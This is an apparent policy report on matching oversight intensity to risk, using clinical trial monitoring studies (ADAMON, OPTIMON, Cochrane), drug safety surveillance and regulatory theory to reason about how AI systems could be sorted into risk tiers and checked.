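# Matching the Intensity of AI Oversight to Risk: Evidence from Clinical Trials and Drug Safety

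## How trials, medicines and AI systems are sorted by risk

Risk-tiered oversight is a way to divide limited scrutiny. A regulator, or the organisation doing the work, sorts trials, products or systems into classes by the harm they might do, then checks the higher classes more closely. Britain's Medical Research Council, Department of Health and medicines regulator set out such a system for drug trials in a joint paper, *Risk-adapted Approaches to the Management of Clinical Trials of Investigational Medicinal Products* (MRC/DH/MHRA, 2011). A trial comparing two blood-pressure tablets that doctors already prescribed every day was Type A, with a risk no higher than that of standard medical care. Its organisers could monitor the data from their own office, and had to visit the participating hospitals only if the data raised a concern they could not settle any other way. A trial of a compound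 that no regulator had licensed was Type C, markedly riskier than standard care, and government inspectors would usually expect its organisers to visit the hospitals.

Most Type A trials could start 14 days after the organisers notified the regulator, provided it raised no objection, while a Type C trial had to wait for approval. Type A organisers could use the licensed medicine's published product information, but Type C organisers had to compile a dossier on the compound's manufacture and effects. A short summary of routine care was enough for a Type A safety plan, whereas the paper's sample form for an imaginary drug, ABC 123, includes daily liver tests, daily checks for pancreatitis and repeated heart tracings. Type B fell between the two and included, for instance, trials of a licensed drug against a new disease. Type B organisers monitored from a distance and visited a hospital when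 they saw a preset warning sign, called a trigger, such as a count of serious adverse events far above or below that of other hospitals. The three bodies adapted these classes from ADAMON, a German project on trial monitoring.

A risk tier is a class of trials, products or systems that receive the same level of scrutiny because someone has judged them similarly risky. Oversight intensity is how often and how deeply those in a tier are checked, who checks them, and what power the checkers have to stop or correct them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include this power in their definition of human oversight, which requires people both to monitor an AI system and to intervene in it. They warn that people who have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm provide only an illusion of control.

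A tier also covers only the kind of risk its designers chose to sort by. Type A referred to the risk from the drug, but a trial of two ordinary tablets can still recruit patients too confused to consent, or let doctors guess which treatment the next patient will get, which spoils the comparison. MRC/DH/MHRA therefore asked organisers to assess such risks separately and to add monitoring wherever they found a weakness.

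### Who checks a trial

The division of labour in clinical trials comes mainly from E6, the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. The current version is the third revision, E6(R3). The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), gives the central role to the sponsor, which is the company, university or other body that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing the trial. Investigators, usually doctors, run the trial at each hospital or clinic, called a site.

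A trial's sponsor wants the trial to succeed and is also responsible for most of the day-to-day checking. It appoints monitors, who check the work as it proceeds and must not take part in running the trial at the site they monitor. It may also appoint auditors, who are independent of the trial and its routine monitoring, to examine whether the procedures as a whole are sound. To protect the auditors' independence, regulators do not routinely ask for audit reports, but they may request one when they suspect serious rule-breaking. Regulators also send their own inspectors to sites, sponsors and contractors. An ethics committee must approve the trial before anyone enrols, and it reviews the trial again at intervals that depend on the risk to participants. For some trials, the sponsor also sets up an independent data monitoring committee, which studies the accumulating results and can recommend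 stopping the trial.

The traditional core of a monitor's site visit is source data verification, which means comparing the data recorded for the trial with the original patient records. The monitor also confirms that participants consented before joining and met the entry criteria, that staff reported adverse events on time, and that the pharmacy stored the trial drug properly and gave the right dose to the right people. Monitors also learn things that are never entered in a database. According to FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), guidance from the US drug regulator, a visit gives a sense of how attentive a site is to detail and whether the investigator supervises the staff. Dirks, de Viron and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Financial Return on Investment of Risk-Based Quality Management Implementation*, put the cost of one visit at $3,600, plus $800 for travel.

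In central monitoring, statisticians and data managers check trial sites without travelling to them. They search the pooled data from all sites for gaps, outliers and odd patterns, such as measurements that vary too little between patients to be believable. They can review every site at once, but they see only the data that the sites have entered.

### From checking everything to proportionate checking

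For years, drug companies checked nearly everything in their major trials. FDA noted that they typically visited each site every four to eight weeks, at least partly because they believed the agency preferred frequent visits and verification of all the data. US regulations required monitoring but did not prescribe a method, and the first edition of E6, in 1996, left sponsors to fit their monitoring to the trial's purpose, design, size and complexity. Some academic and government groups visited sites only once every two or three years, and the large ISIS and GISSI heart-attack trials had no regular site visits at all, yet regulators relied on their results. In Britain, however, according to MRC/DH/MHRA, fear of breaking the EU trial rules that took effect in 2004 made some public bodies reluctant to take part in trials, while others added procedures that raised the cost.

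FDA set out to correct the impression with a 2011 draft, its first specific guidance on sponsors' monitoring since 1988 according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Draft Guidance* (2011), and issued the final version two years later. The agency recommended risk-based monitoring, which means checking a trial in proportion to its assessed risks instead of checking all data at all sites. It advised sponsors to identify in advance the data and procedures whose failure would endanger patients or the result, and to focus their monitoring on those. A few random errors in patients' ages seldom matter, but a few errors in the outcome that the trial exists to measure can change its conclusion. FDA later issued follow-up guidance on how to put this into practice. In Britain, MRC/DH/MHRA conceded that there was "little empirical evidence" on how well the common monitoring methods worked, and FDA conceded the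 same, including for site visits.

E6(R3), which ICH adopted in January 2025, makes proportionality one of its principles. The sponsor first identifies the factors critical to the trial's quality, such as a sound measurement of the main outcome. For each risk to those factors, it weighs how likely the harm is, how easy it would be to detect and how much damage it would do. It then chooses controls, including, where useful, an acceptable range for the trial as a whole, perhaps a maximum share of patients lost to follow-up. If the trial leaves that range, the sponsor has to look for a systematic fault. The sponsor repeats this review as the trial proceeds. The standard has changed most clearly on central monitoring. Under the 1996 edition, sponsors could rely on it entirely only in exceptional circumstances, but under EMA's current text they may use it on its own. EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical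 practice* lists 23 July 2025 as the date the main text took effect in the EU and 15 January 2027 as the date for an annex on less traditional designs, such as trials run partly outside clinics.

Practice has moved more slowly. Dirks and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells monitoring software, cite industry figures showing that large companies apply some part of the risk-based approach in 63% of their active trials and smaller ones in 48%. In *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) ask researchers who write trial protocols to state how, and how often, someone will monitor the trial, or to explain why nobody will.

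Checks can be matched to risk without sorting trials into tiers. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, dropped Types A, B and C in *Clinical trials for medicines: guidance on quality and risk proportionality* (2026) and now expects a separate risk assessment for every trial. It still uses classes where it has to decide quickly how closely to read an application. HRA's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026) announced a fast-track route for lower-risk "notifiable trials", which absorbed the MHRA's old notification scheme for Type A trials. According to a law firm's briefing, Jones Day's *UK Clinical Trials Enter a New Regulatory Era* (2026), a trial may qualify if it uses a UK-authorised drug as authorised, if the regulator approved a closely comparable trial in the last two years, or if an authority in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the United States has already approved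 the trial. Trials in children or pregnant women do not qualify. The EU already has a class of low-intervention trials, and a proposed Biotech Act would add another, for "minimal-intervention" trials, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025).

The British schemes use self-classification, in which the developer, sponsor or reporter (here, the sponsor) chooses the tier and the regulator at most reviews that choice. For a notifiable trial, the MHRA has 14 days to object. Under *Clinical trials for medicines: notifiable trials*, applicants should declare in a cover letter any further features that could raise the risk, and the regulator may audit applications or insist on a full review. Self-classification saves officials' time, but it gives the decision to the party with the most to gain from a lighter tier. The MHRA acknowledges in *Clinical trials for medicines* that trial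 teams often put speed and financial milestones ahead of quality.

### Medicines after approval

Some of a medicine's harms surface only after approval, when its use expands from perhaps a few thousand trial patients to anyone whose doctor prescribes it. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 people on the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is roughly 0.95.

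Regulators therefore depend heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused harm tells the manufacturer or the authorities. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, and in the EU they have 15 days for a serious case and 90 days for a non-serious one. Analysts then search the collected reports for safety signals, which are information suggesting a new or changed risk that calls for investigation. One common method compares proportions. If liver injury makes up 5% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, the ratio is 5, which is high enough to justify a closer look at whether the drug harms the liver. The ratio doesn't show how often liver injury actually occurs, because the database omits patients who took the drug without problems and an unknown number of injuries that nobody reported.

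Once a safety signal is confirmed, the regulator can change the product information, restrict the medicine or take it off the market. It can also require the company to carry out a safety study after approval, which does not depend on doctors noticing a problem. Under the EU's additional monitoring scheme, medicines selected for closer attention, including those with a new active substance, carry an inverted black triangle on their leaflets to encourage reports of side effects. The triangle normally stays for five years. It increases oversight only to the extent that doctors and patients respond to it.

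### Two ways of sorting AI

AI systems fall into risk tiers by use or by capability. Under the first approach, software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or reads medical scans belongs in a high tier, even if the program is simple, because its mistakes can deprive people of work, credit or a correct diagnosis. The EU's AI Act sorts many systems this way, and Gaube and colleagues note that its Article 14 requires human oversight of the high-risk ones. The second approach considers what a general model can do regardless of who uses it, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Stricter safeguards apply above a capability threshold, which is a level of ability or a stand-in for it, such as the computing power used in training. Both approaches can apply to the same model, as when an employer uses a general chatbot to assess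 job applications. The chatbot is then a hiring tool, although its capabilities haven't changed.

### How a tier can fail

Tiers fail in four main ways. One is misclassification, where something is placed, by mistake or on purpose, in a tier that does not match its real risk. The 2011 British scheme allowed Type A status for an unlicensed use of a licensed drug if that use was established practice and had enough published evidence behind it, but an honest investigator could easily overrate the evidence. Misclassification can also put a harmless trial in too high a tier, where it must meet extra requirements that protect nobody.

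Gaming means deliberately arranging a product, a description or a measurement to get into a tier with lighter oversight without lowering the risk. For example, a vendor might present hiring software as a scheduling aid, or a developer might stop training just short of a computing threshold.

Even when the risk tier is correct, there can be a detection gap, meaning that the tier's checks miss harm or rule-breaking or find it late. For example, if a site never enters a patient's stroke in the trial database, central monitoring may miss it, while a monitor who reads the patient's hospital file might notice it.

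Drift is a change in a system, its use or its surroundings that alters the real risk while the tier stays the same. The remedy is re-tiering, which means moving the system to a higher or lower tier after its first classification. Trial regulators have long had rules for this. Under the 2011 scheme, organisers could amend a Type A trial without involving the regulator if the change stayed within the drug's licence, but they needed approval if it went beyond it. Today the MHRA expects sponsors to review their risk assessment after an amendment, an unexpected safety pattern or a serious reaction that raises doubts about the trial's conduct.

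### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

Medical experience is more useful for understanding misclassification, gaming and detection gaps than drift, because a drug's molecule stays fixed after approval. Its risk can still change, since doctors may prescribe it to new kinds of patients or at new doses, but reports from different years can be combined because they concern the same substance. Regulators pay close attention to changes in the product. MRC/DH/MHRA wanted trial organisers to provide stability data even if they only ground up a licensed tablet to disguise it for a blinded trial. Under E6(R3), a sponsor that significantly changes a drug's formulation during development needs the results of any necessary further studies before giving the new version to participants.

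An AI developer can replace the model behind a product overnight without changing the product's name, so an earlier version's clean safety record is weak evidence about the current one. A customer can also connect the system to a web browser or a payment account, or use it for work the developer never considered. According to Gaube and colleagues, the main difficulties of overseeing AI include performance that changes over time, systems that act on their own over many steps, and ever shorter intervals between development and release.

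## What theory says about dividing scrutiny by risk

The case for risk tiers starts from a fixed budget. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. An agency in that position has to decide where its next check will do the most good. The expected benefit of a check is the chance that something is seriously wrong, times the chance that the check leads to a correction, times the harm the correction prevents. If the result is higher for software that reads medical scans than for a spelling checker, the agency can prevent more harm with the same number of checks by moving one from the spelling checker to the scan reader. Repeated checks of the same system usually find less each time, however, so at some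 point the next check does more good elsewhere. A lower tier should therefore get fewer checks, but not necessarily none.

### Why the highest risk is not always the best target

Some risks are hard to reduce by checking. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) illustrates this with two imaginary companies. Millco poses 80 units of risk, but it has one site and cooperative managers, and £5,000 of enforcement would cut its risk to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, but it has many sites and disorganised managers, and the same money would cut its risk only to 70. A regulator that always pursued the highest score would spend the £5,000 on Scatterco and remove 20 units of risk instead of 60.

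Black and Baldwin advise regulators to assess a firm's risk and its willingness to change separately. If unwillingness to change raised the risk score, inspectors would go where they achieve least for the money. If it lowered the score, firms would learn that resistance brings lighter oversight. With separate scores, the regulator can choose openly between tackling the largest risks and tackling those that are cheapest to reduce. In *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2016) consider this kind of choice unavoidably political.

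The two aims can also lead to much the same targets. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most, and nearly as many as that by choosing those with the most expected injuries. OSHA's main weakness was relying on old injury records, which are an imperfect guide to current hazards.

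A regulator can also miss a large risk by assessing each of its small sources separately. In *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012), Black and Baldwin describe thousands of farms that each wash a little effluent into the same river. Each farm is low-risk, but together they can pollute the river badly. The article also distinguishes sites that could never do much harm from sites that are low-risk only because they are well managed. A well-run chemical store can become dangerous when its manager leaves, even if the building and its contents stay the same.

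### A worked example of misclassification and drift

A hypothetical example shows how classification errors add up. Suppose a regulator sorts 1,000 AI systems into two tiers, and 100 of the systems are truly high-risk. The regulator correctly places 80 of those 100 in the upper tier but wrongly places 10% of the other 900 there too. The upper tier then holds 170 systems, 80 of them high-risk, and the lower tier holds 830, 20 of them high-risk.

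Even this imperfect sorting is useful. With 170 checks, the regulator could examine the whole upper tier and reach 80 high-risk systems, compared with about 17 if it chose 170 systems at random from all 1,000.

If drift turns 5% of the low-risk systems into high-risk ones each year and nobody re-tiers anything, about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) of the systems that started as low-risk are still low-risk after two years. The lower tier started with 810 low-risk systems, of which about 79 have become high-risk, bringing its total number of high-risk systems to about 99. The upper tier started with 90 low-risk systems, of which about 9 have become high-risk, bringing its total to about 89. More than half of all the high-risk systems are now in the lower tier, although the regulator has made no new mistakes.

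Drift also changes where the next check should go. At the start, 47% of checks in the upper tier reached a high-risk system, compared with 2.4% in the lower tier. If all high-risk systems are equally dangerous, checking an upper-tier system a second time was better than checking a lower-tier system for the first time, as long as the second check did at least 5% as much good as a first check of the same system. After two years, the proportions were 52% and 12%, and the second check had to do at least 23% as much good. A budget that was sensible when the regulator set up the tiers can therefore become wasteful as systems drift.

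In many inspection systems, two years is a short gap between inspections. Black and Baldwin cite a parliamentary report from the 2007–08 session, according to which Britain's workplace safety inspectors visited the average firm once every 14.5 years.

### What an unchecked tier hides

A regulator that checks only the upper tier learns when it has classified a system too strictly, but rarely when it has classified one too leniently. In the example, its inspectors would find that 90 of the 170 systems did not need close scrutiny, and developers would no doubt point this out. Nobody would find the 20 high-risk systems in the lower tier unless one caused visible harm. The regulator would therefore have much more evidence for relaxing its criteria than for tightening them. It also could not calculate that its classification catches 80% of high-risk systems, because that figure depends on the 20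 it has not found.

Complaints fill only part of this gap. Black and Baldwin note that the public will report a river that has turned purple, but that complaints are largely useless against pollution that seeps in from many places. An AI system that unfairly rejects a small share of job applicants would be similarly hard to notice, since each applicant sees only one decision.

The direct remedy is to check some of the lower tier at random. Suppose the regulator picks systems from the original 830 without picking any twice. The chance that the first is correctly placed is 810/830. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 809/829, and so on. The product of these fractions is the chance of missing all 20 misplaced systems, and it falls just below 5% at the 115th check. A random sample of 115, or 14% of the tier, therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. After the two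 years of drift, when the tier holds 99 high-risk systems, 24 checks are enough.

Finding one misplaced system is much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 115 would include about three on average, but finding three could mean there are anywhere from about six to nearly 60 in the whole tier. If the sample contained none, the regulator could be fairly confident that the tier had fewer than 20, but not that it had none. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every high-risk system they check. If they recognise only half, they need about 230 checks for the same chance of finding one.

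If a form puts a system in the wrong risk category, inspectors who use the same form are unlikely to notice the mistake. Black and Baldwin call this problem "model myopia", meaning that officials become committed to a set of historical risk indicators and stop noticing anything else. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, a review for the British government, wanted regulation to "always include a small element of random inspection" to test whether the risk assessments were valid. Black and Baldwin add that such inspections reveal new risks only if inspectors look beyond the usual framework. For example, when Britain's safety inspectors began working from topic packs, they were unsure what to do about dangers they saw that the packs did not cover.

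### Incentives at a boundary

A sharp boundary between tiers gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied an OSHA plan that targeted workplaces whose reported rate of injury and illness cases exceeded a cutoff, so inspections increased sharply at that point. A firm slightly above such a cutoff could avoid much of the scrutiny by preventing an accident or by leaving one out of its records. For a firm far from the cutoff, one case more or less would not change its tier.

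Self-classification makes this incentive stronger. The firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and it writes the description and chooses how to measure the risk. Suppose the upper tier would cost a developer an extra £100,000, and there is a 5% chance that someone will catch a wrong classification. The developer saves money on average by understating the risk unless the fine is more than £2 million, which would bring the expected penalty above £100,000. If nobody checks the lower tier, a fine of any size will fail to remove the incentive.

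OSHA faces this problem because its data come from employers. An article for the Center for Progressive Reform argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules, while they miss dangerous firms that report inaccurately. OSHA therefore also inspects some workplaces that look safe. According to the US Department of Labor, OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) allows the agency to select workplaces with high or rising injury rates, workplaces with rates well below their industry's average, and workplaces that failed to submit data. HIPAA Journal reports that the agency chooses the low-rate workplaces at random. Inspecting low-rate and non-reporting workplaces is meant to check whether employers' figures are reliable and to discourage employers from withholding them, as Insurance Journal (2020) explained for an earlier version of the program.

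Regulators' staff respond to boundaries too. Black and Baldwin warn that departments may exaggerate their risks to attract money, that officials may lower a rating because they do not want to intervene, and that an agency that charges higher fees for higher tiers has a reason to assign them. They also expect some officials to score their own agency's performance just below the level at which they would have to act.

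### When a firm's record decides its tier

The gap between tiers can also help the regulator if a firm's tier depends on what inspectors find rather than on what the firm reports. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model. Each firm is in either a light group or a strict group, which has more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the strict group, and a strict-group firm that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

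Cason and Gangadharan's figures show why this can work. In the light group, a firm has a 20% chance of inspection each period and pays a fine of 50 if the inspector finds a violation. In the strict group, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300. Complying costs 200 per period, more than the expected fine of 150 in the strict group, so a firm that ignored the future would never comply. But if a firm that passes a strict-group inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the light group, and values each future period at 90% of the one before, then never complying would cost a firm in the strict group 1,500 in total. Complying only while in the strict group would cost it about 877.

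Under these rules the firm spends about 69% of its time in the light group, and inspectors visit it in about 29% of all periods. If the regulator inspected every firm with the same 29% probability, a violator would pay only about 88 per period on average, even at the higher fine, and no firm would pay 200 to avoid that. Linking inspections to a firm's record therefore produces some compliance, while spreading the same number of inspections evenly would produce none.

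The drawback is that this firm complies only in the strict group, so it breaks the rules 69% of the time. The light group is attractive partly because firms are free to break the rules there. In Harrington's model, firms with very low compliance costs comply in both groups, and firms with very high costs never comply. For firms in between, being in the light group is no evidence of good behaviour.

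Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students, who earned money according to their choices. With a compliance cost of 200, students in the strict group broke the rules in 37% of their decisions when the chance of return was 90%, and in 49% when it was 10%. The model predicts 0% and 100%, respectively. In the light group, with the 90% chance, they broke the rules 89% of the time. The reward of lighter treatment therefore influenced the students, but much less sharply than the model predicts. Companies may respond differently from students, although Cason and Gangadharan cite data on American paper mills and Canadian petroleum storage sites that are consistent with the model. Another explanation for the original puzzle is *regulatory dealing*, in which an agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

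Record-based tiers also depend on accurate inspections and a way for firms to leave the strict tier. Cason and Gangadharan describe a version with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. If inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up there and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proposed a cheaper version of Harrington's scheme that moves firms into the strict group at random, instead of inspecting them in the light group, and releases them only after a clean inspection.

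Inspections also need consequences. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution reduced violations statewide by about two-thirds the following year, because other plants took notice. An additional fine improved compliance much more than an additional inspection did.

### Objections to random checks and finer tiers

Random checks cost money and mostly fall on firms that have done nothing wrong. In the worked example, about 112 of the 115 checks would go to correctly placed systems, and the same effort could cover two-thirds of the upper tier. Black and Baldwin also cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on compliance and that longer gaps between them make hardly any difference. This weakens the case for routine visits to low-risk sites.

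The cost is easier to justify if the aim is to measure classification errors. An inspector then only has to check whether a system is in the right tier, and can save the full inspection for those that are not. OSHA's 2020 rules let inspectors stop after reviewing the records if incorrect data had put a workplace on the list. Black and Baldwin regard random selection as bad luck for the firm rather than unfair treatment, and point out that publicity can make it a deterrent. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) also recommends keeping some randomness, because firms can otherwise predict whom the agency will visit.

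Regulators can sometimes monitor a whole tier more cheaply than by visiting every site. Ireland has more than 300,000 septic tanks, far too many to visit regularly. In a workshop that Black and Baldwin describe, regulators considered sampling the water first and then inspecting the areas where it was polluted. According to LSE's *Making waste treatment safer business*, environmental regulators in Britain later used Black and Baldwin's framework to review how they controlled small sewage discharges.

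Finer tiers would reduce the reward for landing just below a boundary. With two tiers that get one and nine checks a year, dropping below the boundary saves a firm eight checks. With five tiers that get one, three, five, seven and nine checks, dropping one tier saves only two. But officials then have to define and defend four boundaries and assess each firm more precisely. Black and Baldwin doubt that this is worth the money for low risks, which by definition do not deserve much analysis. They suggest a default category for each industry, which local officers can change if they give a reason.

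Vague categories can cause as much trouble as numerous ones. In the blog post *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation*, learninghealthadam complains that American universities often send minimal-risk research through ethics review even though the rules exempt it, and that they kept doing so after the exemptions were broadened in 2018. A clear numerical cutoff would remove much of this doubt, but firms would also know exactly what they have to stay below.

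### Why the error rates have to be measured

The worked example cannot show how many high-risk AI systems are actually in a lower tier, because its error and drift rates are assumptions. Other rates give very different results, even with the same 1,000 systems and the same 10% of wrong promotions:

| High-risk systems caught at first | Low-risk systems that become high-risk each year | High-risk systems in the lower tier at first | After two years |
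|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 20 | 99 |
| 95% | 5% | 5 | 84 |
| 80% | 1% | 20 | 36 |
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 21 |

If drift is 5% a year, a regulator that improves its initial classification from 80% to 95% still has 84 high-risk systems in the lower tier two years later, so it would do better to spend the money on re-tiering. If drift is 1%, the same improvement cuts the number of high-risk systems in the lower tier by about two-fifths. The regulator can learn the drift rate only by checking a sample of the lower tier more than once.

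A regulator also needs to know how often its inspectors are wrong. Some regulators have checked how their old assessments turned out, and Black and Baldwin report that supervisors had routinely overrated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. To calculate how much harm an inspection prevents, a regulator needs many similar cases, such as the slips and trips that injure workers every year. Black and Baldwin consider that calculation extremely hard for rare harms with unfamiliar causes.

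## Randomised comparisons of light and intensive trial monitoring

Regulators rarely find out what would have happened if they had checked less, but in clinical trials, researchers have randomly assigned some hospitals to frequent monitoring visits and others to few or none. The largest such test of risk tiers was ADAMON, the German project from which Britain adapted its Types A, B and C. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomised 213 sites in 11 academic trials to intensive or light monitoring. They assigned whole sites rather than individual patients because a monitor who finds a mistake usually retrains the staff, which affects every patient at the site.

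### How ADAMON sorted trials and divided the checks

ADAMON has three risk classes, K1 (high), K2 (intermediate) and K3 (low). A trial belongs in K3 if its treatment is about as risky as standard medical care, nothing else about the trial poses a special risk to patients or results, its procedures are simple, and staff can measure the main outcome easily and reliably. It belongs in K1 if the treatment is markedly riskier than standard care, or if it is somewhat riskier and the trial has another risk factor. All other trials are K2.

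Three of the 11 trials were K3, including one that compared stitches with staples for closing a temporary opening in the bowel. The other eight were K2, including a trial of nicotine patches for early Parkinson's disease and one of a lung treatment for babies born before 27 weeks. Brosteanu and colleagues left out K1 trials because the risk-adapted plan for them requires almost as much checking as the intensive one.

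At the intensively monitored sites, monitors came at least once a year and compared every data item for every patient with the original records. At the lightly monitored sites, the amount of checking depended on the class. Monitors visited a K3 site once, confirmed the consent of everyone enrolled by then, and checked the key data for at least a fifth of them. Monitors first visited a K2 site after it had enrolled one or two patients, and judged whether it had noticeable problems. If it did, they generally returned at least three times a year and checked the key data for at least half the patients. Otherwise they generally came at least once a year and checked the key data for a fifth. They reviewed this judgement annually, so a site could move between the two schedules, and irregularities in the central data could prompt an extra visit.

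The intensive sites received 5.4 visits on average, and the light sites received 2.7. Intensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site as light monitoring, and 5.2 times as many in the low-risk trials.

Auditors, usually working in pairs, then examined the records of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They had no part in the trial they audited and did not know how closely the site had been monitored. They looked for major findings, which were serious breaches in obtaining consent, selecting patients, giving the treatment, measuring the main outcome or reporting serious adverse events. They did not count mistakes that monitors had already got the site to correct, so the audits measured the problems that remained after monitoring.

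### What "not inferior" means

ADAMON was a non-inferiority trial. Researchers use this design to show that a cheaper or easier option is not worse than the usual one by more than a tolerable margin, which they set before seeing the results. The ADAMON team would accept light monitoring if it raised the share of patients with major findings from 7% to no more than 12%.

They expressed this margin as 0.60 on the logit scale, the natural logarithm of the odds. If 7% of patients have a major finding, the odds are 7/93, or about 0.075. Adding 0.60 on the logit scale multiplies the odds by e^0.60, or about 1.82, which raises them to about 0.137, equivalent to 12% of patients. Light monitoring would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect lay below 0.60.

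Light monitoring passed the test comfortably. The estimated effect was −0.04 (interval −0.40 to 0.33), where zero means no difference and a negative number favours light monitoring. This estimate means that light monitoring multiplied the odds of a major finding by about 0.96, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39.

The auditors found many more problems than expected under both intensities. The team had expected major findings in 5% to 10% of patients, but the auditors recorded them in 61.6%, with a range from 18% in one trial to 99% in another. This makes the margin less reassuring than it looked at the planning stage. If 60% of patients have major findings under intensive monitoring, a margin of 0.60 would allow 73% under light monitoring, an increase of 13 percentage points instead of the planned five. The result was more precise than the margin required. Brosteanu and colleagues calculate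 that intensive monitoring could have reduced the share of patients with major findings by at most 8.2 percentage points.

Results also varied between trials. In one trial, all but one of the 68 audited patients had a major finding, so there was almost no room for either approach to do better. In another, the intensively monitored sites had major findings in 27.5% of audited patients and the lightly monitored sites in 49.0%, but only 13 sites were audited. Chance could explain the variation between trials, but a study of 11 trials could easily miss a kind of trial in which lighter checks do harm.

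Many of the findings were clerical. Of the 292 problems with consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. Others could have affected patients or results. In 227 cases staff ignored a rule for adjusting the treatment, and in 95 they never assessed an outcome the trial was meant to measure.

### Serious events that stayed unreported

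ADAMON's main measure gave the same weight to a serious adverse event that a site reported late and one that it never reported. The difference matters for patient safety because a late report can still lead the sponsor to warn other sites or stop the trial.

The auditors found 128 late or missing reports at the intensively monitored sites, of which 23 (18%) were missing. At the lightly monitored sites they found 162, of which 50 (31%) were missing. That is about three unreported events per 100 audited patients under intensive monitoring and nearly six under light monitoring. The rates of late and missing reports combined were much closer, at 17 per 100 patients under intensive monitoring and 19 under light monitoring. Intensive monitoring apparently did little to make sites report on time, but it led them to report more events eventually.

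This comparison was exploratory and did not adjust for differences between trials and sites, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Still, there may be a gap in detecting the information a sponsor uses to judge whether a trial has become dangerous, and the overall finding of non-inferiority hides it.

### OPTIMON's less reassuring result

A French study, OPTIMON, addressed the same question but did not reach the same conclusion. *OPTIMON* (Chêne and Journot, 2006) describes a plan to compare full checking with a lighter approach in 1,800 patients. The study sorted research projects into four risk levels, A to D, and excluded D, the riskiest. In the intensive group, monitors verified all data for all patients. In the other group, they concentrated on the main quality criteria, and at level A they made a first visit only if a major problem was found.

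The doctoral thesis *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency* (Klatte, 2022), which reprints a systematic review of monitoring studies, reports OPTIMON's results. OPTIMON included 759 patients at 68 sites, less than half the planned number. They came from 22 projects, seven of which were observational studies rather than randomised trials. After monitoring, 40% of patients in the light group still had a major error in consent, eligibility, safety reporting or the main outcome, compared with 34% in the intensive group. A committee confirmed the errors without knowing which group each patient was in.

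After statistical adjustment, the relative difference was 8% in favour of intensive monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. OPTIMON's organisers had set a margin of 11%, the largest loss they were prepared to accept, so they could not claim non-inferiority. The study could not rule out a loss twice that size, though it did not prove that light monitoring was worse. When the review appeared in 2021, the organisers had presented these results at a conference but had not published a full report, so the analysis is harder to scrutinise than ADAMON's.

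The two groups differed most on eligibility. In the light group, 12% of patients had a major eligibility error, compared with 6% in the intensive group. Monitors often have to read through a patient's medical records to confirm eligibility, and light monitoring leaves most of those records unread. Consent errors were more common in the intensive group, affecting 10% of patients compared with 7% in the light group. The light group used a modified consent form that staff could check remotely, and Klatte considers a check before enrolment a good preventive measure. Even a quick check at that stage can prevent an invalid enrolment that a thorough check several months later could only record.

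Intensive monitoring cost 3.4 times as much as light monitoring in OPTIMON, counting travel and the monitors' time.

### The pooled estimate

The review that Klatte reprints was done for Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of medical research. According to the summary in Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, the reviewers searched the literature up to March 2021 and found only eight studies that had compared monitoring methods prospectively. Combining ADAMON and OPTIMON, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). For every 100 patients with a major error after intensive monitoring, there would be about 103 after light monitoring, but anything from 81 to 133 is plausible.

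Cochrane reports moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior to intensive monitoring, but the upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.33, suggests a more cautious reading. If a third of patients had major errors under intensive monitoring, multiplying that share by 1.33 would raise it to about 44%, which OPTIMON's organisers would not have accepted. The full review is more guarded than the summary and says that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies.

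The reviewers graded their certainty separately for errors and for costs:

| Comparison | Certainty about errors | Certainty about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or extensive monitoring of sites | Moderate | Low |
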